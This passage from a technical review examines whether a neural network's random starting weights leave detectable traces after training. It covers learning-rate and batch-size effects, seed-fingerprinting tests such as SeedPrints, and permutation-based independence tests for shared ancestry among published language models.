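The first clock depends on batch size because g would shrink to zero on the full dataset once the network fits it, but on random batches g keeps fluctuating, and it fluctuates more when the batches are smaller. The second clock is the quantity that also sets the direct share of the starting weights. The third clock applies to Adam because Adam divides the gradients of u and v by different amounts, so the terms proportional to η no longer cancel. D can then change faster, but it may not shrink. In simulation, Adam moved D only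 from −35 to about −27 on the full dataset before the gradient vanished, but brought it to about zero with random batches.

The clocks can advance at very different rates per epoch, so epochs are the wrong unit. For SGD, a learning rate ten times as high advances the clock 100 times as fast. A batch one-eighth the size advances it 64 times as fast per epoch, because there are eight times as many steps and each advances the clock eight times as far. The table compares SGD runs without weight decay. Its clock readings don't account for the gradual fall of the learning rate in the 300-epoch runs.

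| Batch size | Starting learning rate | Epochs | SGD clock | Accuracy gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.0007 | 26.5 |
| 128 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.012 | About 26 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 300 | 0.07 | 23.8 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.8 | 21.9 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 300 | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| 128 | 0.1 | 300 | 7.3 | 8.1 |

The gap shrinks as the clock reading rises, whichever setting raises it. At the settings in the first row, reaching a reading of 4.7 would take about 1.9 million epochs. The weight-decay clock has a similar threshold. With batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.01, the gap was 17.4 points at a reading of 0.94 and 0.9 points at 4.7. Das and colleagues have a proof of how the clocks arise for linear networks only, and they use the clocks to organize the results for real networks. Several runs in the table also used a single seed, so the evidence supports the order of the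 readings better than any exact threshold.

### How much of this is a learning-rate effect?

ResNet-9 uses batch normalization, which rescales each unit's summed input to a standard mean and spread across the batch, so doubling all of a unit's incoming weights leaves its output unchanged. But doubling them also halves the gradient, and because the weight vector is twice as long, a step at the same learning rate rotates it only a quarter as far. For weights followed by batch normalization, plain SGD from a start c times as large takes the same path, apart from scale, as SGD from the original start with the learning rate divided by c².

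The effective learning rate in these layers falls by a factor of 625 as σ rises from 0.1 to 2.5. A low learning rate often leads SGD to solutions that do worse on new images, so the runs with large initial weights might have done badly for this reason alone. If so, runs with the same ratio of learning rate to σ² should reach similar accuracy. Das and colleagues' results with batches of 128 include three pairs of runs whose ratios are close enough to compare.

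| Learning rate / σ² | Learning rate | σ | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 85.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 84.8% |
| 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 82.8% |
| 0.031 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 81.7% |
| 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 72.7% |
| 0.0031 | 0.01 | 1.8 | 67.8% |

The first two pairs match well even though their scales differ by factors of 10 and 3.6. The third pair differs by 5 points, and its slightly lower ratio probably explains about one of them. With batches of 128, most of the 26-point gap looks like a learning-rate effect, though a few points may come from something else. The match does not hold with batches of 16 and a learning rate of 0.1, where accuracy at σ = 1.0 was 81.1% instead of the 88.1% predicted by the ratio. Those networks had fitted only about 91% of the training images, and layers without normalization still respond to the full learning rate.

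The same reasoning helps explain why SGD preserves the scale. Rescaling normalized weights does not change the output, so the gradient is always perpendicular to them and each step can only lengthen them. Without weight decay, weights that start large stay large, and their effective learning rate stays low. Adam cancels the gradient's size, so its effective learning rate varies by a factor of about 25 across these scales, compared with 625 for SGD.

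Das and colleagues acknowledge that a larger starting scale reduces the effective step size, and treat the scale as a useful tracer for that reason. But they set out to learn whether random networks' preference for simple functions survives training, and their main result is weak evidence on that question. The starting scale persists and affects behaviour, but probably mostly by slowing learning. Multiplying the learning rate by σ² in the normalized layers would directly test whether slower learning explains the effect.

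Networks initialized at the same scale still start from different random weights. At each scale, test accuracy across the ten SGD networks trained with batches of 128 had a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.7 points. The seed changed both the initial weights and the order of the data, so the draw of weights alone is unlikely to have had a large effect on accuracy.

### Telling language models apart by their text

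Language models allow a more sensitive test, because their text can differ even when their scores are equal. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained models with 1 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens. Three of them differed only in their random starting weights. Each continued the first 50 characters of up to a million web pages, and the researchers trained a classifier to tell which model had produced a text.

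On new texts, the classifier was right 39.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. A simpler classifier that used only token counts was right 38.0% of the time. When both the initialization and the data order changed, the two classifiers reached 46.1% and 44.5%. Changing only the data order affected word frequencies more than changing only the initialization. These differences are small compared with those between unrelated models. For six public models from different developers, the better classifier reached 85.0%, compared with 16.7% by chance.

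The effect on any one text is slight, but an accuracy of 39.9% on single texts would still be enough to identify a model from many texts. If the classifier does equally well on all three models and splits its errors evenly, a vote over 1,000 independent texts would pick the right model more than 99% of the time.

Suzuki and colleagues did not test models with the same starting weights and the same data order. Tang and colleagues found that even such models can drift apart when only the number of processors changes. Some of the 6.6 points above chance may therefore come from training amplifying any small difference, rather than from anything specific to the starting weights. The Suzuki experiment also used only one set of three models, so its error bars show variation across splits of the text but not across sets of models.

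The researchers also trained models on 1 trillion tokens and repeated the test at six points, the first after 10 billion. The models became harder to tell apart during training, whether they differed in starting weights or in data order. Weight decay may contribute to this. At the settings used for the 100-billion-token runs, it would leave about half of the starting weights' direct share at the end of training, and about 0.2% if the run were ten times as long. But the decay of the starting weights cannot be the whole explanation, because models with the same starting weights and different data orders also converged. Suzuki and colleagues suggest that all the models approach the same distribution of text as they see more of the same data.

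### What changes across fifty pretraining runs

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public set of repeated runs. It adds 45 runs to the Pythia models, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each seed changes both the initialization and the data order, so the results show their combined effect.

Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds, and models of the same size improved at about the same training steps. Van der Wal and colleagues also trained small classifiers to read grammatical and topical information from the models' activations, and these did about equally well for every seed. Scores for gender bias varied more, but the researchers attribute this to unreliable tests rather than real differences between the models.

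Individual answers were much less stable. Agreement between seeds, measured with Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for identical answers), settled at about 0.5. On a test with four equally common answers, that means two models choose the same answer about 62% of the time. Agreement was higher early in training, at about 0.7, probably because the models all began by choosing the same wrong answers.

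Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel found a similar pattern in next-token predictions. Models with different seeds first became more alike, then diverged sharply, and then slowly converged again. Larger models converged faster in this last phase, and the smallest did not converge at all. This fits the convergence Suzuki and colleagues saw in 1-billion-parameter models and suggests that the disagreement in PolyPythias may overstate how much larger models differ.

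Two of the 50 runs were outliers, with accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both were among the ten largest models, and both had sudden jumps in their training loss. If all 50 runs were equally likely to be outliers, the true outlier rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 14%. The rate may depend on size, but ten runs at the largest size are too few to tell.

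The outliers' weights began to look unusual long before their accuracy dropped. But van der Wal and colleagues could not reliably predict a run's final accuracy from its weights until at least step 120,000 of 143,000. The failures are also weak evidence about the effect of starting weights, since an unlucky data order could have caused them.

### A start that selects among equally good solutions

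In a small enough task, researchers can trace what a network learned back to particular features of its random start. One such task is modular addition, where sums wrap around at a fixed number p, like the hours on a clock. With p = 59, 40 + 30 = 11. A network can solve it by placing the numbers around a circle and adding their angles. The number t gets the angle 2πkt/p, where k is the circle's frequency.

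For p = 59 there are 29 frequencies. Because 59 is prime, multiplying every number by a suitable constant modulo 59 turns any frequency into any other, so no frequency is inherently better for the task. A random initialization contains a little of each. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) found in *Survival of the Fittest Representation* that training usually keeps three to five frequencies and shrinks the rest almost to zero.

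To test whether the starting embedding determines which frequencies survive, they generated ten random embeddings and trained 50 networks from each, varying the other starting weights and the training examples. A frequency's strength in the starting embedding had a correlation of 0.85 with how often it survived. This survival rate is an average over many networks, so the outcome in a single network is less predictable than the correlation suggests.

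To predict whether individual frequencies would survive, Ding and colleagues trained a classifier on each frequency's starting strength and its rate of change at step 4. The classifier was 83.8% accurate. But if only three to five of 29 frequencies survive, always predicting that a frequency will die is right 83 to 90% of the time. The classifier's accuracy is therefore good evidence of predictive power only if the data contained similar numbers of survivors and non-survivors.

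Their interventions are more convincing. A frequency survived nearly every time when they made it much stronger than the others before training, and rarely when they made it much weaker. When they left only two frequencies with substantial strength, the stronger one always survived. Even then, some networks strengthened a frequency that had started at almost nothing, so starting strength does not fully determine which frequencies survive.

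He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain how a small initial advantage can decide which frequency dominates a unit. They study a network with one hidden layer, where each unit's incoming and outgoing weights both contain a mixture of frequencies. Each frequency has a magnitude and a phase, which is its position along the wave. The outgoing phase should be twice the incoming one, and the phase error is the deviation from this. They prove, for a simplified version of the network, that the frequency with the largest starting magnitude and the smallest phase error grows exponentially faster than the others until it dominates the unit.

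In He and colleagues' experiments with p = 23, each of the 512 hidden units ended up with a single frequency, and together the units covered all 11. In a network this wide, the random start determines which unit handles which frequency, but the network uses every frequency whatever the seed. In Ding and colleagues' networks, the start also influences which frequencies the network uses, and two such networks can get every sum right while using different frequencies.

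## Statistical tests that recover a language model's random seed

Researchers know which features of the initialization to track in modular addition, but not in a language model, so *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical test instead. It feeds the same random inputs to two models, such as a trained model and an initialization it may have come from, and checks whether their outputs are correlated. In small models, the test matched each trained model to its own initialization after about 10 billion tokens of training. The test can confirm a suspected seed, but finding an unknown one would require testing every candidate.

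### Favourite tokens in untrained models

The test grew out of the observation that untrained transformers favor certain tokens. Li and three colleagues, all of whom also worked on *SeedPrints*, fed untrained models sequences of random tokens and recorded which token each model ranked first as the next one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each token would rank first about 0.002% of the time if all were equally likely to do so. The table shows how often the most frequent token ranked first, for two seeds and sequences of 64 to 1,024 tokens.

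| Untrained model | How often its favourite token came first |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 style, 12 layers | 2.6 to 6.75% |
| GPT-2 style, 1.2 billion parameters | 3.95 to 10.2% |
| LLaMA style, 12 layers | 0.06 to 0.09% |

Li and colleagues used the same embeddings and output layer for both seeds, so only the layers in between differed. In the 1.2-billion-parameter model, each seed had its own preferred token, which stayed the same at every sequence length. In the smaller GPT-2 model, one of the two seeds had a different preferred token at each length.

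The effect is far weaker in the LLaMA-style model. Its most favoured token came first in only six to nine of 10,000 sequences, and that token changed with sequence length for both seeds. Chance alone would produce a preference almost as strong, since the most common token in 10,000 uniform draws from LLaMA-2's 32,000 tokens usually appears four or five times. The p-values, the probabilities of a result at least this extreme by chance, range from 0.03 down to 0.000002, so the preference is probably real but slight.

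Tong and colleagues also report that, in a LLaMA-style model, about 20% of tokens account for the predictions on 80% of 10,000 inputs. If they mean 20% of the whole vocabulary, choosing tokens uniformly at random would give almost the same figure, because most tokens would never be chosen in so few draws.

### How the preference arises

A transformer represents each token as a vector and passes the vectors through alternating attention and MLP blocks. An attention block gives each position a weighted average of the vectors at that position and earlier ones. An MLP block separately multiplies each vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The model then scores every possible next token by how well that token's output vector lines up with the final vector at the last position. If different sequences all end with vectors that point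 in similar directions, the same token will repeatedly get the highest score.

Li and colleagues trace this shared direction to the nonlinear function. On random inputs, the sum that reaches a hidden unit is negative as often as positive, but a ReLU never outputs a negative number, so the unit's average output is positive. The second matrix turns these averages into a fixed vector that is part of the block's output for every input, and the random weights determine that vector's direction.

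A short calculation gives the size of the effect. If two inputs are unrelated and each unit's input has a variance of 1, the average product of the unit's two outputs is 1/(2π), and its average squared output is 1/2. The expected cosine similarity between the block's two output vectors is the ratio of these, 1/π, or about 0.32. It would be zero with an activation function that is symmetric around zero, such as tanh.

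A second MLP block changes a similarity of ρ to

[√(1 − ρ²) + (π − arccos ρ)ρ] / π,

which raises 0.32 to 0.49. Attention has a much stronger effect. When it averages T vectors, their shared part survives while their individual parts mostly cancel, and the similarity between two sequences becomes T/(T + π − 1). For 128 tokens that is 0.98. In simulations, Li and colleagues measured 0.31 after one MLP block, 0.49 after a second MLP block and 0.98 when attention followed the first block instead.

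These figures come from a simplified network that replaces attention with a plain average and omits normalization and residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. In a complete 12-layer GPT-2 model, the similarity was 0.46, falling to 0.25 without attention and to about zero without the MLP blocks. The link to the favourite token also holds up reasonably well, since the favourite was the token that best matched the shared direction in 76 of 100 untrained models.

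Normalization matters because GPT-2 uses GELU, a smoother function than ReLU that is almost a straight line near zero. Without normalization, GELU's inputs have a standard deviation of only about 0.011 and hardly reach the curved part. Normalization raises the standard deviation to about 0.55.

The mechanism may also explain why the LLaMA-style model has such weak preferences. Models of this type normally multiply the output of an asymmetric function by a second random projection of the input. That projection is negative as often as positive, so the product averages close to zero and only a weak shared direction can form. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, their mechanism is weakest in the types of model they used to test the fingerprint, since Qwen models use the same kind of function.

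### The dispute over the blank slate

Li and colleagues show that some untrained transformers strongly prefer certain tokens, and argue that these favourite tokens refute the view of an untrained model as a blank slate. But training changes next-token predictions so much that the frequency of the favourite token no longer reliably identifies the model's initialization, as Tong and colleagues acknowledge. People who hold the blank-slate view could accept that an untrained model has preferences and still believe that data replaces them.

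Li and colleagues' second argument concerns the attention sink, the tendency of many trained language models to give the first token a large share of their attention regardless of its meaning. In an untrained model, attention averages roughly evenly over the tokens so far, so the variance of its output at position i is about 1/i of the variance at the first position. Li and colleagues propose that models learn to attend to the first token because this higher variance sets it apart.

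To test this, they trained small LLaMA-style models for 200,000 steps, multiplying attention outputs by √(i/T) to even out the variance across positions, where i is the token's position and T is the maximum sequence length. Attention sinks almost disappeared, and perplexity barely changed, from 21.33 to 21.02 on one dataset and from 30.36 to 30.48 on another.

The result is good evidence that the uneven variance contributes to attention sinks. But the multiplication stayed in place throughout training, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the starting state from the effect of a permanent change in the architecture. The imbalance is also the same for every seed, so it cannot be used to tell whether a particular random draw persists.

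### How the test works

The February 2026 paper by Li and colleagues describes the test as follows:

1. Feed both models the same random sequences. These consist of random vectors instead of real tokens, so no sequence can match memorized text. Record the final hidden vector at the last position, or the scores for all tokens.
2. Average each dimension of the output over all the sequences, and list the m dimensions with the highest averages for each model.
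3. Keep only the dimensions that are on both lists.
4. For each of these, calculate the rank correlation between the two models' values, using Kendall's tau. This takes every pair of sequences and checks whether the models agree on which one gives the higher value. Tau is the share of pairs on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree.
5. Run the same procedure on two tables of independent Gaussian random numbers, which stand in for two unrelated models. This is the null distribution.
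6. Test whether the real correlations tend to be higher than the Gaussian ones. A p-value below 0.01 counts as evidence of shared lineage.

Tong and colleagues found an average correlation of only about 0.006 between an untrained model and its later checkpoints. If this is Kendall's tau, the two models put 50.3% of pairs of sequences in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. With 10,000 sequences, the tau for a single dimension has a standard deviation of about 0.0067 by chance, so a correlation of 0.006 in one dimension could not be distinguished from noise. The average over 50 independent dimensions has a standard deviation of about 0.0009, which puts 0.006 more than six standard deviations from zero.

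The test therefore detects a trace. For influence on behaviour, the text classifiers that Suzuki and colleagues trained are more direct evidence.

### Results in small models

Tong and colleagues trained 12-layer LLaMA-style and Qwen-style models from four seeds each, all on the same 10 billion or so tokens of web text in the same order. They then continued training the models from one seed on either children's stories or computer code. As a control, they did the same with models from another seed, which had seen the original web text in a different order. The table gives p-values from a t-test on the hidden vectors.

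| Comparison | LLaMA style | Qwen style |
|---|---|---|
| Random start with the model trained from it | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻²⁴ to 4 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Random start with a model trained from another seed | 0.035 to 0.43 | 0.026 to 0.29 |
| Trained model with its descendant, after stories or code | Below 10⁻²⁰⁰ | Below 10⁻²⁰⁰ |
| Trained model with the control, after stories or code | 0.73 to 0.94 | 0.26 to 0.61 |

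The test gave the right answer every time, whether Tong and colleagues used hidden vectors or token scores. The evidence was weaker with token scores, where the p-values for a random start and its own trained model were between 0.0001 and 0.006. The much smaller p-values after training on stories or code come from comparisons with an already trained model, so they don't show that the random start became easier to detect.

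Even the good results would not always be enough to find an unknown seed. There are about 4.3 billion possible 32-bit seeds, so searching all of them with a 1% risk of any false match would require a p-value below about 2 × 10⁻¹². If p-values this small are accurate, all four Qwen-style models would pass and all four LLaMA-style models would fail. A short list of likely seeds would make the search much easier.

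Tong and colleagues compared their test with four other fingerprints based on weights or internal representations. After training on code, all four failed to identify the LLaMA-style descendant. With the Qwen-style models, only one missed the descendant, although another wrongly reported a match for the control. The failures after training on code therefore depend partly on the type of model.

Whether a rival method fails also depends on the threshold for a match, which Tong and colleagues set at a similarity of 0.8. One such method calculates the cosine similarity between all the weights of two models. It gave 0.58 for each LLaMA-style random start and the model trained from it, which they count as a failure. But in their tests of trained models from different seeds, it gave only about 0.3. That similarity probably comes from the normalization weights, which start at one in every model.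 In a network with on the order of 100 million weights, the gap between 0.3 and 0.58 is far too large to be chance. Anyone who has the starting weights could probably recognize these models more easily by comparing the weights directly.

### Can the p-values be trusted?

The two papers describe different tests but report the same results. In the 2025 version, Tong and colleagues select the dimensions with the lowest averages, because they expect training to disturb these less. They also rescale the values to sum to one and use Gaussian tables with only as many columns as there are shared dimensions. The 2026 version selects the highest averages and repeats the selection on full-width Gaussian tables. The hidden-vector p-values for all 12 LLaMA-style comparisons between seeds and starts match to the last printed digit. The null distribution uses fresh random numbers, so two separate calculations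 would almost certainly give different p-values. At least one description probably does not match the procedure that produced the numbers.

The columns of the Gaussian tables are independent, but the hidden dimensions of a real model are often correlated, so fifty of them may hold only as much information as ten independent ones. The average correlation between unrelated models would then vary more than it does under the null, and some p-values would be too small. Li and colleagues checked the null against about 2,500 pairs of untrained models and found that the correlations closely followed a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. But they did not check trained models, whose dimensions may depend on each other differently.

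Of the 20 published hidden-vector comparisons between different seeds, 16 gave a p-value below 0.5 and three gave one below 0.05. An accurate null would give about ten and one. This suggests that the p-values are slightly too low, though the evidence is weak because several comparisons share a model. The p-values are also noisy. One pair of untrained Qwen-style models gave a p-value of 0.45 in one order and 0.13 in the other, even though the procedure treats both models alike.

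None of the twenty comparisons produced a false match at the 0.01 threshold, but twenty are too few to establish a false-alarm rate of 1%. Tong and colleagues also ran the test on 696 pairs drawn from 58 published models. The detection rate for derived models exceeded the false-alarm rate for unrelated ones by 99.2 percentage points, so the false-alarm rate was at most 0.8%. The p-values therefore seem good enough for a yes-or-no answer, though the extreme ones should not be read literally.

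Those unrelated models were trained on different data, however, and shared data might also make models look alike. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, gave 32 published models 250 prompts, such as the beginning of a sentence about a country's capital, and measured the overlap between the models' 20 most likely next tokens. Models trained separately on identical data overlapped by 0.48 on average, compared with 0.39 for fine-tuned models and their bases and 0.22 for models with no known relationship. Correcting for shared vocabulary lowered the first two figures to 0.35 and 0.33, so by this measure, models trained separately on the same data are about as similar as a fine-tuned model and its base.

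Tong and colleagues claim that training on identical data does not make models' fingerprints converge. But each comparison they offer as evidence is between a trained model and an untrained one, which has seen no data. The controls in the stories and code experiments are more relevant, because both models in each pair had trained on the same web text. None of these controls gave a false match. Tong and colleagues do not compare two finished models that differ only in their starting weights.

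### Longer training and larger models

The two preprints demonstrate recovery of a random start only in small models after short training. If their checkpoint labels count steps, the Qwen-style runs lasted roughly 32,000 steps. With the learning rate and weight decay from the earlier example, that would leave about 62% of the starting weights' direct share, compared with less than a billionth in the Olmo 3 models. The cosine similarity of 0.58 also suggests that this training left much of the start in place. These results are therefore weak evidence that the same test would work after trillions of tokens.

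The published version makes a broader claim in more cautious language. In the ICLR 2026 abstract, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the biases "weak in magnitude" but still detectable throughout training. In another abstract of the same paper, listed by the ML Anthology, they also report tests on "large-scale pretraining trajectories". Such tests could extend the result to realistic training if they compare later checkpoints with the weights at step 0, rather than with an early checkpoint that already reflects what the model learned from data.

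As of December 2026, no independent group appears to have published an attempt to replicate *SeedPrints*, successful or not. Wu and colleagues cite it but do not test it. Researchers could attempt a replication with the roughly 7,000 checkpoints that van der Wal and colleagues released from their repeated Pythia runs. If these include the weights at step 0, researchers could compare every random start with every model of the same size after 143,000 steps of training. That would give 10 matching pairs and 90 non-matching pairs per size.

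The tests on larger models address a different question. Tong and colleagues compared LLaMA-2-7B, a pretrained 7-billion-parameter model, with five models that other developers made by training it further.

| Descendant of LLaMA-2-7B | Further training (tokens) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-finance | 5 million | 10⁻⁴¹ |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 370 million | 10⁻⁹⁶ |
| WizardMath | 1.8 billion | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
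| Meditron | 48 billion | 0.0005 |
| Code Llama | 500 billion | 0.002 |

All five pass, but the starting weights are pretrained, so a match may not depend on LLaMA-2-7B's original random initialization. In their ICLR abstract, Tong and colleagues describe detection after fine-tuning as considerably easier and warn that it can give a false sense of safety.

The table also gives some reason to doubt that the test would detect a large model's random initialization. Code Llama's further training used about a quarter as many tokens as LLaMA-2's pretraining, yet it left even the pretrained model's strong signature barely detectable. Using more random sequences would make the test more sensitive, but it would also make any mismatch between the Gaussian null and real models look statistically significant.

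Pretrained weights matter more than the random seed in disputes over copied models because, as Tong and colleagues point out, a seed has no clear copyright status. A copier could also disguise a model by reordering its hidden dimensions, which would probably defeat this test too. The 58-model benchmark covers six kinds of modification, including fine-tuning, merging and quantization (storing the weights at lower precision), but not reordering. *Independence Tests for Language Models* develops one test that can withstand reordering and another that gives exact p-values under stricter assumptions.

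## Tests of whether two published models share an ancestor

*Independence Tests for Language Models*, by Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), calls two models independent if they were trained from independent random starting weights. Two models with different seeds are therefore independent even if they were trained on the same data, or if one was trained to imitate the other's answers. A fine-tuned model is not independent of its base, because both started from the same random weights. The tests compare the weights of the trained models, so they don't require either model's seed.

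### How the numbering of units preserves the start

Suppose a language model learns a hidden unit that responds to dates. Because of permutation symmetry, the data cannot determine whether it is unit 17 or unit 90. SGD, Adam and most other training rules treat all hidden units alike, so only the random initialization and noise during training can determine which unit it is. Once unit 17 responds to dates, further training is unlikely to move this function to another unit, even if weight decay shrinks the starting values to almost nothing. Two models trained from different seeds may both have a unit for dates, but it will have the same number in both only by chance.

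In *Matrix-Driven Instant Review*, Zhang (2025) showed that a model can recover the order of the numbers in its token representations after its embedding table is replaced. The experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model that represents each token as a list of 896 numbers. Zhang replaced its embedding table with one for a different set of tokens, with every value set to zero, then trained the whole model on 12 billion tokens and checked whether the positions in the new table lined up with those in the old one. After 1.6 billion tokens, 110 of the 896 positions lined up, rising to 828 after 3.3 billion and all 896 after 4.8 billion. Because the new table started at zero, the order must have come from the other layers, which still used each position for the same purpose as before.

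Zhang also trained four models with 291 million parameters, using two seeds and two datasets. Models with the same seed matched clearly even when one had trained on general web text and the other on mathematics, while models with different seeds did not match even when trained on the same data. This is direct evidence that the order survives training from a random start, although the longer runs lasted only about 31,000 steps if the models saw their data once.

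### An exact test by shuffling

The same symmetry makes an exact test possible if one of the models, A, meets two conditions. First, reordering A's units must not change the distribution of its random starting weights, which is true if the weights are independent draws from the same distribution. Second, reordering the units before training must change only their order in the trained model. Every ordering of A's trained units was then an equally likely outcome of training.

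The test measures the similarity between models A and B with their units in the actual order, then shuffles A's units many times and measures the similarity after each shuffle. If the models are independent, the actual order is as likely as any other, so its similarity could rank anywhere among the shuffled results. If they are related, it should rank at or near the top.

For an example layer with three units, the table gives the cosine similarity between the incoming weights of each unit in A and each unit in B.

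| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| A2 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| A3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

In the actual order, the similarities add up to 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.4. The other five orders give 1.3, 1.2, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. If the models were independent, the actual order would have the highest total one time in six, so the p-value is 1/6. With four units the smallest possible p-value is 1/24, and with ten it is about one in 3.6 million.

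The p-value is valid whatever data the models were trained on, and the proof assumes nothing about how B was made. A developer can therefore test someone else's model without trusting their claims about it. The proof fails if A's training rule depends on a unit's index, for example by giving each unit its own learning rate.

Shuffling is slow, and with 99 shuffles the p-value cannot fall below 0.01. Zhu and colleagues therefore also use a faster version. It finds the one-to-one pairing of A's units with B's that gives the highest total similarity, and then calculates the rank correlation between the paired numbers:

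r = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (h(h² − 1)).

Here h is the number of units and dᵢ is the difference between the two numbers in pair i. If the models are independent, the pairing is random and r is close to zero. If 5% of 10,000 units pair with the unit that has the same number and the rest pair at random, r is about 0.05. The probability of getting an r at least that large by chance is about 3 in 10 million. Each layer gives its own p-value, and the test combines them into one.

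### Results on public models

Zhu and colleagues tested 21 public models with the architecture of Llama-7B, a language model from Meta. These form 210 pairs, of which 69 share an ancestor, and the tests identified all 69. Comparisons of Llama 2 with four of its descendants gave p-values below 2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, too small for a computer's standard number format. Comparisons with four independent models gave p-values from 0.16 to 0.88.

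One of the descendants, Llemma, had trained on 750 billion more tokens than Llama 2, 37.5% as many as Llama 2's own pretraining used. Another, Code Llama, had a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁸ in this test, but only 0.002 in *SeedPrints*, which compares outputs. Zhu and colleagues found that Code Llama's next-token predictions differed more from Llama 2's than those of two independent models did, so comparing outputs can even be misleading about ancestry.

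The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, to Llama 2-70B. The p-value was again too small to represent, while Llama 3.1-70B, which has the same architecture, gave 0.57.

To check that shared data do not cause false matches, the researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the same dataset, with different random initializations and data orders. At four checkpoints, the last after 18 billion tokens, the exact tests gave p-values between 0.06 and 0.93.

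### Finding a reordered copy

The exact test requires both models to have the same architecture. A copier can defeat it by shuffling the units after fine-tuning, so that the p-value is no longer low. A high p-value is therefore weak evidence of independence if someone had a motive to hide the connection, although a low one is still strong evidence of a common ancestor.

For such cases, Zhu and colleagues built a second test that aligns the units before comparing them. It relies on the gated MLP blocks in most current language models, which compute D(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux). Each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, one row of G and one row of U, and multiplies the two results. They run the same text through both models, pair the units by their G values, pair them again by their U values, and check whether the two pairings agree. If unit 17 of the original has become unit 90 of the copy, both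 pairings should link 17 with 90.

With alignment, the test no longer gives exact p-values. Two independent models could each learn a unit for dates, and both pairings might then link those units even though the models have no common ancestor. This seems to be rare in practice. Across the 141 independent pairs, the results were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be, and for every related pair the result was practically zero.

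The two models trained on the same data are slightly less reassuring. At successive checkpoints, the alignment test gave 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03. Chance could easily produce such a decline in a single pair, but so could gradual convergence on the same features. Since 18 billion tokens is less than 1% of Llama 2's pretraining, a control that ran for a trillion tokens would be much more informative.

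Another experiment shows that the alignment test responds to more than shared initialization. In a descendant of Llama 2, the researchers replaced one MLP block at a time with a randomly initialized block twice as wide, and trained it to reproduce the old block's outputs. The test still linked the new blocks to the originals, which makes it hard for a copier to evade. But because the new blocks started from their own random weights and learned only by imitation, they count as independent under Zhu and colleagues' definition, and the test was detecting what they had learned to do.

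The alignment test can also compare individual layers. Meta had disclosed that it made Llama 3.2-3B by pruning Llama 3.1-8B. Zhu and colleagues compared all 896 pairs of layers from the two models and identified which layer of the larger model each layer of the smaller one came from. They counted results below 0.0001 as matches, so if the results behave like p-values, chance would produce about 0.1 false matches across the 896 pairs. The units that survived pruning came from all over the original layers. Zhang's method recovered a similar map for Llama 3.2-1B, which appears to have kept the first six of the 8B model's 32 layers, then every third one, and the last two.

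### What other fingerprints measure

HuRef, by Zeng and colleagues, multiplies certain weight matrices together so that a reordering of the weights cancels out, then compares the two models' products by cosine similarity. Zhu and colleagues found other changes to the weights that evade this test while preserving the model's output. According to Wu and colleagues, REEF runs the same inputs through two models and compares how their activations arrange those inputs. Models that learned similar things may therefore score high without sharing any weights.

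*Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces GhostSpec, which also multiplies attention matrices together but keeps only the singular values of the products. One version compares these values layer by layer, and a lighter one compares their trend across layers. The table shows some of the paper's similarity scores, which have a maximum of 1.

| Method | Llama 2 and Llemma | Llama 2 and a reordered copy | Mistral-7B and a merged descendant | Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-6B (unrelated) |
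|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of weights | 0.51 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| REEF | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| GhostSpec, trend | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| GhostSpec, layer by layer | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.06 |

Plain cosine similarity does badly on the reordered copy, as expected. REEF detects the copy but barely separates Mistral-7B's descendant from an unrelated model. GhostSpec does best overall, but Wang and colleagues report each method's highest possible score on their 55 pairs, which means choosing the cutoff already knowing which pairs are related.

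Two other fingerprints summarize each weight matrix in a single number that doesn't change when the units are reordered. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard deviation of the weights in each attention matrix, plotted from the first layer to the last. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how gradually the largest values in each matrix's spectrum tail off.

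These two methods lack the argument behind the exact test, which is that units are numbered arbitrarily, so separate training runs have no reason to number them the same way. The spread of the weights in a layer depends on the learning rate, the weight decay and the layer's depth, so two developers with similar recipes could get similar curves from different random starts. Zhang and colleagues themselves treat the shape of the spectrum as a sign of how well a layer has trained. These fingerprints therefore need to be checked against models trained with the same recipe from different seeds.

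Zhang's *Matrix-Driven Instant Review* comes closer to the exact test. It finds the rotation that best maps one model's embedding table onto the other's, and then checks how close this rotation is to a plain reordering. If c is the total overlap with the best reordering of n positions, the bound on the p-value is

ln p ≤ ln(n!) − c²/2.

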